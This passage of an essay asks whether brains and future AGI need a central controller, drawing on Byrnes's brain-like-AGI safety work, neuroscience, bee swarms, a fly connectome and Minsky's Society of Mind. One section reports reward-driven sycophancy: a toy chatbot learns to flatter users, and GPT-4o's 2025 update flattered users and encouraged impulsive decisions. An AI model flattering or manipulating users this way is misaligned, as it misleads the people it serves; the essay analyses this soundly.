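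"Top-down" is therefore a confusing term for this kind of control. A drive is a goal, so when hunger changes how the brain responds to a smell, the influence is functionally top-down. But anatomically, much of it travels upwards, from the hypothalamus and brainstem to the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem are also very old, and all vertebrates have versions of them. Someone who expects to find goals at the top of the brain might look only in the prefrontal cortex and miss the circuits that made food or safety matter.

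### Byrnes's learner and its steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has turned this view into a theory of the whole brain and of future AGI. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain according to whether its parts learn from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits. It triggers some reactions by itself and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. This division splits the traditional limbic system, placing the amygdala in the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus in the steering subsystem.

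Byrnes uses this division to explain why humans and squirrels learn such different things with broadly similar machinery. A human brainstem might reward social status, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. The division also explains why the brain has two visual systems. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience and nobody could predict which cells will represent birds. So the reaction depends on a separate, innate visual system in the midbrain.

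The same difficulty applies to more abstract goals. People feel shame at a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, yet no innate circuit could contain the concept "colleague". According to an Asterisk magazine essay about the theory, Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem from whatever the learning subsystem is representing. If thoughts about a certain colleague regularly precede an innate distress signal, an assessor learns to connect the two. The essay cites supporting evidence, such as the roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in fruit flies, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, but says that the anatomy and the algorithms still need a great deal of work.

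The theory implies that the developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its steering subsystem, and that intelligence alone would not give the system humane motives. Byrnes thinks that a few drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence, at least early in training. Human social instincts probably aren't, because people with very unusual social instincts can still reason, plan and do science. Developers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects them to combine the necessary drives with invented ones, because the invented ones are easy to program and nobody yet understands how the brain produces kindness or guilt.

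### One learner, two characters

The behaviour a system learns depends heavily on its reward. Suppose users often ask a chatbot about business plans with a serious flaw, and it can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each reply, starting at 0. After each attempt, it moves that reply's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. Once it has tried both replies several times, it settles on the one with the higher estimate.

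Suppose one copy of the chatbot gets its reward from an expert, who gives 1 for pointing out the flaw and 0 for praise. After three attempts at each reply, its reward estimates are 0.88 for pointing out the flaw and 0 for praise, so it learns to criticise. Another copy gets its reward from users' ratings, which average 0.4 for pointing out the flaw and 0.9 for praise. If each attempt receives the average rating, its estimates after three attempts are 0.35 and 0.79, so it learns to flatter. Both copies use the same learning rule and may be equally good at spotting the flaw.

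A mixture of the two rewards does not necessarily produce a mixture of the two characters:

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for candour | Reward for praise | What the chatbot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Candour |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.54 | Candour |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Praise |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Praise |

The chatbot's preference reverses at a weight of two-thirds. A developer who raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would see no change in that preference, and might not expect a much smaller increase after that to reverse it.

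Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. The company began to withdraw it a few days later. The new reward was only one of several suspected causes, so this case does not isolate its effect as the small example does.

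Large language models learn mostly by predicting text, and rewards come later. As the Asterisk essay notes, if such models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's theory is less useful for understanding them. The GPT-4o episode suggests that at least the part about rewards still applies.

### Does an autonomous AI need emotions?

Byrnes leaves the choice of drives to the programmer, whereas Gros asks how a machine could choose among goals for itself, which he calls the motivational problem. An autonomous intelligence always has far more possible goals than it can pursue, and limited information, time and computing power for choosing among them. In theory, it could calculate which action best serves a utility function, a single long-term measure of success. Gros doubts that anyone could write such a function for a general intelligence, or that a machine could calculate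 with it fast enough.

Gros argues that emotions solve the problem approximately by selecting a short-term utility function for the situation. An adult playing chess against a rival tries to win. The same adult playing against a young son or daughter may try to lose without making it obvious. The adult's skill is the same in both games, but feelings about the opponent determine the aim. Gros suggests that emotions have preferred levels, much as bodily variables have set points. An angry person tries various ways of becoming less angry and finds it rewarding when one works. He concludes that emotional control may be necessary for any universal intelligence.

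Gros's premises show only that a general intelligence, with scarce time and computing power, needs some quick way to choose its current aim. A user's instructions or a simple list of priorities could provide one. Gros found it implausible that a highly intelligent robot would wait without emotion until its human boss called on it, but today's AI agents wait in much this way and can then work on a wide range of tasks. His argument is stronger for a system that has to run for months without instructions and divide its time between repairing itself, learning and working. Such a system would need something that does the job of emotions, whether or not it felt anything.

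### The trouble with "limbic" and "reptilian"

Popular versions of this case locate the goals in the limbic system, but that category has serious problems. In *The limbic system*, Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007) trace the word "limbic" to Paul Broca, who applied it to the curved rim of the cortex in 1878. James Papez linked some of these areas and their neighbours to emotion in 1937, and Paul MacLean coined "limbic system" in 1952.

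LeDoux gives several reasons for abandoning the limbic system as a theory of emotion. The hippocampus was its centrepiece, but in the 1950s researchers discovered that damage there severely impairs long-term memory, which is a cognitive function. MacLean's theory also assumed that only mammals have a neocortex, to which it assigned thinking, but later work found a rudimentary equivalent in other vertebrates. After half a century of debate, researchers still had not agreed on criteria for which areas belong to the system. The theory had also become almost impossible to refute, because researchers took limbic activity during an emotional task as confirmation, and when they saw it during a cognitive task, they often assumed that the task had an emotional undertone. Rolls (2015), in *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system*, argues that the amygdala and orbitofrontal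 cortex belong to a system for emotion and value, separate from the one for memory.

Even the amygdala's link with fear is weaker than it seems. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that the amygdala belongs to a circuit that detects threats and organises defence, while the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex. Threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and change the body's state without people reporting fear. Some people with amygdala damage can still feel emotions.

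MacLean also proposed the triune brain, in which a reptilian brain, a limbic system and a neocortex evolved one on top of another. He compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", according to *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, which calls the theory outdated and inaccurate. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, report that neurobiologists have long rejected this layered view of brain evolution, although psychology textbooks still teach it.

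Byrnes accepts this criticism and admits that his own division resembles MacLean's. He replies that neither subsystem came first, because the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had simple learning and steering subsystems, and both have grown more elaborate since. LeDoux's later article gives some support to the first part of this reply by citing striking similarities between the forebrain of the lamprey, a jawless fish from a very old lineage, and those of all other vertebrates. So defenders of central goals can make their case without the limbic system or the triune brain, as long as they name particular circuits, such as the hunger neurons, and show what they do.

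### Many drives and one body

Hunger, thirst, fear and curiosity often conflict, so it isn't obvious that they form a single controller. The theory of Yoshida and colleagues combines all the needs into a single number, which the learner tries to improve. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent moved around a grid to collect four resources while its stores of each steadily ran down. One version had a single neural network with one combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward for only one need. Each of the four scored every possible move, and the agent normally made the move with the highest total score.

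Adding scores allows for compromise. Suppose the hunger network gives 5 points to going west and 0 to going east, while the thirst network does the opposite. If both give 3 points to going north, which has a little food and water, north wins with a total of 6, though neither network ranked it first.

The modular agent stabilised its stores sooner and needed almost no deliberate random exploration, probably because pursuing one need kept taking it to places useful for another. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one store at 20, far above its set point of 5. The single-network agent lost its balance on the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent coped. These were small, artificial worlds, and a single learner can also manage more than one need. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes one that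 kept two needs in balance.

The single-network agent has a central measure of success, whereas the modular agent has four sources of goals and a common step that adds up scores but has no goals of its own. Real brains may combine the two arrangements. Hunger neurons raise the value of food and lower that of cocaine, which suggests that needs compete over a shared reward system, but Bacharach and colleagues leave open whether separate groups of dopamine cells serve different rewards. Hunger can also override other motives. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that stimulating AgRP neurons makes animals seek food even when another drive competes, and that destroying or silencing these neurons causes a profound loss of appetite. By the tests for a central controller, these cells qualify strongly as a controller of eating but only weakly as a controller of anything else.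 The brain centralises a small group of drives, and which of them prevails depends on the state of the body and the situation.

### Can learned values escape?

People fast for religious reasons, pay off debts and devote themselves to mathematics. If learning can produce goals that override the innate drives, those drives are less central than they seem. Byrnes denies that it can, writing that "all motivations come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, no exceptions". On his account, a wish to get out of debt combines innate drives with learned concepts such as money. He argues that the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins is inconsistent in holding that the neocortex has no goals of its own while describing it as longing for a better future against the wishes of an older brain.

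This claim is about where motives come from, and it allows for much independence later on. The Asterisk essay gives the example of young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise their own. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memorised one. The reward mechanism is innate, but what it rewards depends on a learned memory. Learned expectations even affect the hunger neurons. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports that these neurons became more active within seconds when mice faced losing access to food, long before the animals' energy levels could have changed.

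Byrnes's claim of "no exceptions" is also hard to test. A person who fasts for a cause acts against hunger, but a defender can always say that a social instinct was stronger. LeDoux complained that explanations based on the limbic system came after the fact, and the same objection applies here unless Byrnes's theory can predict which drive will win. The evidence for particular drives is much better than the evidence that they account for every human value.

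An animal's drives act on it throughout life, so hunger returns however much the animal has learned. Developers of language models, however, usually apply reward signals only during training. After release, a model acts on the preferences it has acquired, with no hypothalamus to correct them. Any change has to come from outside, as it did when OpenAI put the earlier version of GPT-4o back into service.

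## The case that the brain has no central controller

The thalamus amplified a rule that the prefrontal cortex had already formed, and the hypothalamus makes food attractive without working out how to get it. Neither controls the rest of the brain. The next obvious candidate for a central controller is the prefrontal cortex, which keeps the goal of a task active. But some neuroscientists and philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a controller at all. They think the brain controls itself through many local interactions, much as a flock of birds changes direction without a leader.

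### The homunculus problem

People have long explained self-control by imagining a second person inside the first. Zhou and colleagues cite Plato, who compared reason to a charioteer driving the horses of passion and appetite. In 1974, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a less fanciful version. They suggested that working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, has specialised stores and a "central executive" that directs them. Norman and Shallice proposed a similar supervisory system, which biases the competition between habits.

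Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett write in *A new era for executive function research* (2021) that theories of a central executive assume something has to favour relevant information and damp down the rest, but do not explain how it operates. Suppose a driver ignores a ringing phone because the road is icy. If a central executive blocked out the phone, it must first have recognised the ice, judged the danger and compared it with the value of the call, which is most of what the theory was supposed to explain. A further executive inside the first would raise the same question, and so on without end. This is called the homunculus problem, from the Latin for "little man".

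The homunculus problem does not by itself show that the brain lacks a central controller. A thermostat controls a heating system without an intelligent agent inside it, because comparing two temperatures takes no intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that an explanation can include inner agents as long as each is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain, and the division continues until a machine could do what each part does. Anyone who proposes a central controller still has to say what it computes.

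### Dividing up the executive

In 2001 the neuroscientists Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed a theory that relies less on a central controller. In their theory, perceptions and responses constantly compete, and the prefrontal cortex supports those that fit the current goal. For example, when people see the word "red" in green ink, reading the word comes more easily than naming the colour. If the goal is to name the ink, prefrontal activity strengthens the colour pathway so that they say "green". Zink and colleagues credit this theory with two decades of productive research, but point out that it still makes the prefrontal cortex an executive of sorts.

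The effects of brain damage fit poorly with the idea that the prefrontal cortex is a central controller. Prefrontal damage sometimes spares what psychologists call "executive functions", such as updating working memory, suppressing a habit and switching between tasks. Neither the location nor the size of the damage clearly predicts what problems a patient will have. Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* that cognitive control in rats can survive without the medial prefrontal cortex. That counts against this area being an indispensable controller, though other frontal areas could still be providing the control.

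Brain scanning encouraged researchers to split the executive into several smaller ones. In a typical study, they compare a demanding condition with an easier one and attribute the process they are studying to whichever region is more active. Such studies linked inhibition to part of the right prefrontal cortex, the monitoring of conflict to the anterior cingulate cortex, and flexible switching to the basal ganglia.

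Zink and colleagues object that quite different functions activate much the same regions. Researchers can also mislabel what a region does when they infer its function from its activity. An area that becomes active when people stop an action may be detecting the signal to stop, while a wider network stops the action.

*A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* replaces the central executive, on theoretical grounds, with three interacting components that maintain and protect a goal and select an action to achieve it. This eases the homunculus problem because each component has less to do. But it still assumes that some parts of the mind control others.

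### Control without separate controllers

Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden challenged that assumption in 2017. They accept that control is a different idea from the processes it regulates, but argue that the brain need not have separate parts for the two. When people walk both ways along a crowded corridor, they often form lanes. The lanes regulate everyone's movement but consist only of walkers adjusting to one another. Eisenreich and colleagues suggest that each unit of the brain could similarly control other units and be controlled by them.

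Zink and colleagues support this possibility with examples from animals that live in groups. A school of fish, they write, keeps its shape and direction because each fish keeps a certain distance from its neighbours and follows the average direction of the group. Insect colonies divide up far more complicated work. A honeybee queen lays eggs and releases chemicals that signal her presence, but according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Can leaderless societies get stuff done* (2026), she does not determine which bee does what. The same article mentions that elephants follow a matriarch, so animal groups show that leaderless control is possible, but not that it is the only kind that works.

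Eisenreich and colleagues' argument extends from animals to brains only if neurons resemble these animals in the relevant ways and a distributed system fits the findings about executive functions at least as well as a set of control modules does. They conclude only that the brain's control systems may be distributed. Honeybees' choice of a new nest is a good case for judging how well the comparison holds, because biologists have followed the process almost bee by bee.

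### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, the queen of a crowded colony leaves with thousands of bees, and they need a new home. Scouts search the surroundings for suitable holes. A scout that finds one returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. The better the site seems to her, the more intensely she dances, so good sites attract new scouts faster. These recruits inspect the site and may dance for it too. Scouts lose interest in a site after a while, which helps keep the swarm from settling too early on a mediocre one.

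Scouts for different sites also interfere with each other. The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* describes a "stop" signal, a vibration that a scout directs at bees dancing for other sites. A bee that receives several stop signals quits dancing and becomes uncommitted again. The swarm has decided when enough scouts support the same site, a number biologists call a quorum.

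American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* follows one such decision, which took about 16 hours of dancing over three days in July 1997. In the first half, the scouts reported 11 sites, and none dominated. In the second half, one site gradually pulled ahead, and in the last few hours every dance was for it. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out that most bees never visit any site and most scouts visit only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best. The swarm as a whole compares the sites, though hardly any individual bee does.

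The stop signals matter most when two sites are equally good. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a set of equations for the whole process, and a simplified version shows what the signals do. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and *U* the share that is still uncommitted. At each step, both groups recruit uncommitted scouts and lose members to stop signals:

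change in *A* = 0.5 × *U* × *A* − *s* × *A* × *B*

change in *B* = 0.5 × *U* × *B* − *s* × *A* × *B*

The strength of the stop signals is *s*. Suppose that by luck 12 per cent of the scouts found site A first and 8 per cent found site B.

| Steps | A, no stop signals (*s* = 0) | B, no stop signals | A, with stop signals (*s* = 1) | B, with stop signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
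| 5 | 44% | 30% | 32% | 15% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% | 56% | 6% |
| 15 | 60% | 40% | 92% | under 1% |

Without stop signals, both groups grow by the same percentage at each step, so the ratio between them stays at three to two. If the quorum is 70 per cent, the swarm never decides. With stop signals, both groups lose the same number of bees at each step, which is a larger proportion of the smaller group. Site A passes 70 per cent at the twelfth step, without any bee having to notice the deadlock or have the authority to break it.

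The swarm therefore does three of the four jobs of control without a centre. Dances route information, stop signals resolve conflict, and recruits check a site by inspecting it themselves. But the scouts do not have to agree on a goal, because evolution gave them all the same preference for a good nest. The swarm is a much weaker model for a system whose parts have different goals, or whose goal changes from hour to hour.

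### From bees to neurons

*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* reports that some researchers think neurons in circuits and animals in groups interact in very similar ways, and that modellers have applied optimality analyses from neuroscience to animal groups. In many models of decisions in the brain, groups of neurons gather evidence for rival options and inhibit each other, much as scouts in a swarm recruit supporters and silence their rivals. In Stanford University's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, the biologist Deborah Gordon compares the collective behaviour of ants, which coordinate through simple contacts such as touching antennae, to the modular functions of the brain.

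*Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* describes two important differences between swarms and brains. First, an individual insect can often process information that directly matters to the whole colony. A scout can inspect a hole, judge it and remember where it is, which no single neuron could do, so part of a swarm's intelligence lies in its individual members. Second, groups of insects lack a clear network structure, whereas neurons have lasting connections to particular partners. Those connections allow patterns of communication that a swarm could hardly sustain, including one in which a few cells receive signals from everywhere and send commands back. The absence of a central controller in a swarm is therefore weak evidence that a brain lacks one.

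The argument has to rest more on evidence from brains themselves. Zink and colleagues cite studies in which both prefrontal regions and regions further back took part in basic processing as well as control. Some researchers also regard working memory as a general property of the cortex rather than a special store. The philosopher William Bechtel and a co-author extend the argument beyond the cortex. They hold that many distributed mechanisms make decisions and form a heterarchy, an arrangement with no permanent ranking.

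These findings fit distributed control, but many of them would also fit a central controller that sends its signals widely. Finding the same signal in many regions doesn't show whether one region sent it to the others or the regions arrived at it together. To tell the difference, researchers need to know where the signal appears first and what happens when they block it. In the mouse experiments on the thalamus, the rule appeared first in the prefrontal cortex, so at least for that task the brain was not like a swarm of equal units.

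### Hubs without a chief executive

Zink and colleagues propose that executive functions emerge when widely distributed processes communicate with a pool of highly connected hubs, so they do not treat all parts of the brain as equally important. They recommend studying this with graph theory, which represents brain regions as points and the connections between them as lines.

A brain might have several hubs because such a network still needs few connections and is far more robust than one with a single hub. Linking each of ten regions directly to every other takes 45 connections. If one region serves as a hub, nine connections are enough to put any two regions within two steps of each other, but losing the hub disconnects all the others. With two hubs, each linked to the other and to all eight remaining regions, the network needs 17 connections and stays connected if either hub fails.

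This proposal avoids the homunculus problem because a hub does not have to understand the messages that pass through it. It also implies that the brain is less like a swarm, since damage to a hub should do much more harm than damage to an ordinary region. It does not explain how the brain chooses between two goals that both have access to the same hubs.

Zhou and colleagues favour network control theory, which treats the difference between centralised and distributed control as a matter of degree. Researchers start from a map of the brain's connections and estimate how much input a region would need, and when, to push the whole brain's activity towards a pattern suited to a task. Control can be distributed across the brain and still be very unequal, because some regions can do this much more efficiently than others, particularly those with strongly nested and recurrent connections.

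### The wiring of a fly

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the neurons and their connections in an adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of the spinal cord. Until recently, nobody could trace the routes from the senses to the muscles through the whole nervous system of an animal this complex. The map, called a connectome, contains about 156,000 neurons. The researchers cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, imaged them with an electron microscope and used software to reconstruct the cells. A team of 155 people then spent about three and a half years correcting the software's mistakes.

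They wanted to test what they call the classical theory of behaviour, in which a central executive in the brain receives information from the senses, selects an action and sends commands to the body. On the rival view, many feedback loops each control part of the body, and longer connections coordinate them.

To compare the two, Bates and colleagues estimated how much every neuron could influence every other, which gave about 24 billion scores. Their calculation adds a steady signal to one neuron and follows it through the network. Each connection's weight is its share of the receiving cell's synapses. Suppose a sensory cell provides 25 per cent of the synapses on an intermediate cell, which provides 40 per cent of those on a motor neuron. If there are no other routes, a signal of 1 in the sensory cell becomes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 in the motor neuron. A route with four steps of 25 per cent each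 would pass on only about 0.004. The published scores are logarithms of such values, so they work as a measure of distance.

The fly's nervous system acts through neurons called effectors, including those that drive muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs. For most groups of effectors, the strongest influence came from sensory cells in the same part of the body. For example, sensory cells in the pharynx have the strongest influence on the neurons that move it. Movement changes what these cells sense, which completes a feedback loop. Longer loops add information that the local one lacks. A signal from the crop, where the fly stores food, could slow feeding if the crop is filling too quickly.

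In the map, 1,316 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord and 1,849 ascending neurons run the other way, but there are only 1,031 effectors. Bates and colleagues argue that a central executive could send its commands through a small number of descending neurons, whereas the fly has many parallel pathways with slightly different inputs and outputs. The numbers alone do not settle this, since a single controller could also use many pathways. Stronger evidence is that both groups of neurons have substantial output in both the brain and the cord, so the descending neurons do more than carry commands from the brain.

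One circuit seems to control landing. A descending neuron responds to an approaching surface and could extend the legs. An ascending neuron receives signals from the legs and can inhibit the descending neuron. When a leg touches down, this circuit could stop the extension without a decision elsewhere in the brain.

The researchers grouped the ascending and descending neurons into clusters by their connections, and linked many of the clusters to behaviours such as walking, feeding, grooming and escape. Some clusters seem to settle conflicts directly. In the circuit that responds to threats, one neuron can stiffen all the legs and also activate a second neuron, which inhibits a cell that promotes walking. A threatened fly could freeze because one cluster suppresses another.

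Bates and colleagues also divided the central neurons into 13 networks. Ten of these had above-median influence on at least one group of effectors, which suggests that many networks share control of the body. The exceptions were the network around the central complex, which handles navigation, and the olfactory networks, which include most of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations.

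These two centres seem to supervise particular actions. The central complex compares the fly's heading with its goal and can send corrections to neurons that steer its flight. The mushroom body has a cell that probably responds to smells the fly associates with safety and can suppress a neuron that makes the fly back away. But each centre strongly influences only a small number of ascending and descending neurons. Disrupting either one has limited, specific effects on behaviour, so neither is a central controller by the failure test.

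### Robots built in layers

Bates and colleagues liken this wiring to subsumption architecture, a robot design that Rodney Brooks introduced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986. Most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned a route through it and then followed the plan. They were slow, and a mistake at any stage could spoil everything after it. Brooks instead built robots from layers of complete behaviours, with each layer connecting sensors to motors by itself.

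The lowest layer of his first such robot kept it from hitting things. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could briefly replace the signals inside a lower one, so the robot stopped wandering when it had somewhere to go. The lowest layer kept steering it around obstacles, and would have done so even if the other two had failed.

A later robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices. One set of behaviours moved it in front of a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when its own behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. The robot's parts coordinated through their effects on the world, without a shared plan.

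Such robots coped well with cluttered rooms but struggled with tasks that required memory or many planned steps, and many roboticists later added a planner on top of the reactive layers. The fly's centres for learning and navigation play a similar role. In both, the lower layers can do a lot on their own, and the higher ones matter when the right action depends on something the animal or robot cannot sense at that moment.

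### How much a wiring diagram can show

The influence scores are estimates from anatomy, and Bates and colleagues write that they are no substitute for experiments. The scores do not distinguish excitation from inhibition. They cover only signals that pass through synapses, so they leave out the slower chemical signals that change the state of the whole brain. Influence falls with every step, so short routes score highest, and many local routes are short. A controller that seldom intervened, and did so through several intermediate cells, could get a low score even if its interventions were decisive.

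The map is also incomplete. Only 18 per cent of the synapses have an identified cell on both sides, although the connections between known cell types agree well with earlier maps. Researchers already knew the function of only 9.3 per cent of the ascending and descending neurons, and Bates and colleagues inferred the roles of the rest from their connections. All the data come from one female fly, which had turned right in 70 per cent of 582 choices in a maze, a stronger preference than most flies show. This preference is unlikely to affect the broad pattern of local loops but could affect the details of steering.

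### A controller made of four neurons

Other researchers answer the homunculus problem by building a controller too simple to need explaining. In *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026) simulate a memory system that can follow short stories in an artificial language. It has neurons for attributes such as "black" or "cat", and memory neurons that can bind several attributes into a bundle. The binding works through a fast form of learning that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active.

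Four more neurons control the memory. One detects new input, one detects input that matches an existing bundle, and one detects input that matches several bundles. The fourth suppresses the whole memory system, for instance at the end of a sentence. All four follow the same basic rules as the other neurons, adding up their inputs and gradually returning to a baseline.

Suppose the model receives the equivalent of "There is a black cat. The cat is …?" At the first attribute, the novelty neuron becomes active and the model allocates a free memory neuron, to which both attributes bind. At the end of the sentence, the suppression neuron clears the activity, but the strengthened connections remain. When "cat" appears again, it reactivates the bundle, which reactivates "black", so the model can complete the sentence. If the story had included two cats, the ambiguity neuron would have made the model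 wait for more information.

An earlier version of the model used hand-written rules to decide when to store or retrieve something, and van Gils and colleagues acknowledge that it was open to the homunculus objection. The new version has a dedicated controller with no intelligence of its own. Van Gils and colleagues also suggest that a similar model by other researchers failed on some tasks, such as telling apart two items with overlapping attributes, because it had no control system.

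This is a good answer to the claim that a controller must contain a little man, or homunculus. But a simulation cannot show that the brain has such neurons, and the modellers decided in advance which conditions the four neurons would detect. The controller manages one memory system and does not choose the model's goals. A controller for a whole mind would have to recognise far more situations, and the homunculus problem would return if nobody could explain how it did so.

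### Is supervision a form of central control?

Bates and colleagues describe the links between the fly's modules as hierarchical, and the higher layers of a subsumption robot override the lower ones. A defender of central control can fairly say that both systems are hierarchies. But the fly's supervising modules each have limited control. The modules for walking and escape strongly influence posture, those for flight steering and head movement influence each other, and no module in the map controls all the others.

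The human prefrontal cortex shows a clearer ranking. Badre reviews studies in which areas near the back of the frontal lobe handled simple rules, and areas further forward handled rules that depended on a wider context or on goals people had to keep in mind for later. One experiment shows why such a ranking is useful. Children and adults learned which of two buttons to press for each of several cartoon characters, but before applying these rules they had to look through the characters by pressing the right-hand button every time. People slowed down at characters that would later require the left-hand button, and children slowed down more than adults. The children had absorbed the new rule immediately, but they had more trouble keeping it separate from the task they were doing.

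There is also some evidence for a general-purpose control system. The neuroscientist John Duncan predicted that one set of brain areas, which he calls the multiple demand system, would become active during any difficult task. Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2013 by comparing hard and easy versions of a wide range of verbal and spatial tasks, and found that a consistent set of frontal and parietal areas in each person was more active during the hard versions. Other studies have linked the system to general intelligence and to following new rules.

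This is the kind of positive prediction that Badre asks for. But the system seems to be two networks rather than one, since damage to either reduces the connections within it but not those between the two. Researchers disagree about what each network does. The theory that the frontmost areas coordinate everything under one goal is also unproven, because *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* calls it an open question how and where the brain combines plans for the future with the control of perception and action.

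The multiple demand system is most active during hard tasks, and an AGI would constantly face hard and unfamiliar ones. A fly mostly faces problems that its ancestors also faced, so evolution could build a circuit for each. The fly's wiring is therefore better evidence about how an AGI could handle routine actions than about how it should approach a problem that none of its parts was designed to solve.

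## The case for a society inside one mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that a mind could cope with unfamiliar problems without a central controller if it had enough different parts and enough ways for them to use each other. He set out this theory in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In its glossary, he calls the opposite view, that a person's thoughts and decisions come from one centre of control, the "single-agent fallacy".

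### A robot that played with blocks

The theory grew out of a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students developed at MIT in the late 1960s. They connected a camera and a mechanical hand to a computer so that it could copy structures made of children's blocks. According to Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, this took hundreds of small programs, and no single method was good enough even for seeing the blocks. In *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) recalls that they tried a dozen ways of finding the blocks' edges. None worked well alone, but combinations did better. At first, information flowed only from the camera towards the hand, so later stages could not correct earlier mistakes. The researchers had to add paths in the other direction.

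Many AI researchers of the time pictured a problem solver differently. Singh quotes Allen Newell, who wrote in 1962 that it should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" like an explorer in open country. Minsky and Papert found that a single problem solver of this kind had too much to do, even in a world of wooden blocks.

Minsky calls any part of a mind an agent if it is simple enough to understand by itself. His agents are therefore much smaller than today's AI agents, and closer to a single subroutine. An agency is a group of agents viewed in terms of what they achieve together. The agency Builder, for example, makes towers by turning on an agent called Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put. Get in turn uses Move and Grasp. None of these agents could build a tower alone. In *Components and Connections*, one of the book's essays, Minsky points out that a list of the agents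 is not enough to predict what Builder does, because that also depends on how they are connected.

The word "society" can wrongly suggest that a mind resembles a group of people. Minsky reserved the word "community" for human groups to avoid that suggestion. Singh adds that each agent does one narrow thing, unlike a person, who is general-purpose. Minsky had been less careful earlier. An unpublished draft that he and Papert wrote in the 1970s described "sub-persons" who hold conversations inside the head, and one of his later papers compared the mind to a human administration.

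### Memory without a librarian

The most common agent in the theory is the K-line, whose only function is to turn on a particular set of other agents. Suppose someone mends a dripping tap. A K-line forms and connects to the agents active during the repair, including those for gripping the spanner and those that represent which way the thread turns. The next time a tap drips, this K-line turns the same agents on again and restores part of the earlier state of mind. According to Singh, many K-lines also preserve the false starts and surprises along the way.

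K-lines also let agencies work together without a common language. Minsky thought it almost certain that the brain's specialised parts represent things differently and, as he put it in *In-Sight*, "share no common language code". When someone thinks of an apple, one K-line can turn on "round" in the agency for shape, "red" in the agency for colour and "sweet" in the agency for taste. The colour agency does not need to interpret the taste agency's code.

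Agents without a direct connection can share a bundle of wires. Each signal uses a random subset of the wires, a scheme that Minsky took from the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. With 50 wires and five per signal, there are about 2.1 million possible signals. Three unrelated signals occupy at most 15 wires, and the chance that these include all five wires of another given signal is about 1 in 700. Several messages can therefore travel at once, and agents learn from experience which patterns matter to them, so no central router is needed.

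### Censors, suppressors and the B-brain

A mind made of many fallible methods needs ways to avoid their typical mistakes. The block-building robot sometimes tried to put a block on top of itself. A suppressor would let this idea form, then stop the action until the mind found an alternative. A censor would act earlier, intercepting the states of mind that usually precede the bad idea (MIT Media Lab, *Society of Mind* slides, 2015). For the robot, that might be when its list of places to put a block still included the block itself.

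Minsky thought suppressors were easier to build than censors and needed less memory, but were much less efficient because the mind has already wasted effort by the time they act. He suspected that agents like censors make up the larger part of human memory. That would be difficult to confirm because, as he admitted, it is hard to study what people do not think.

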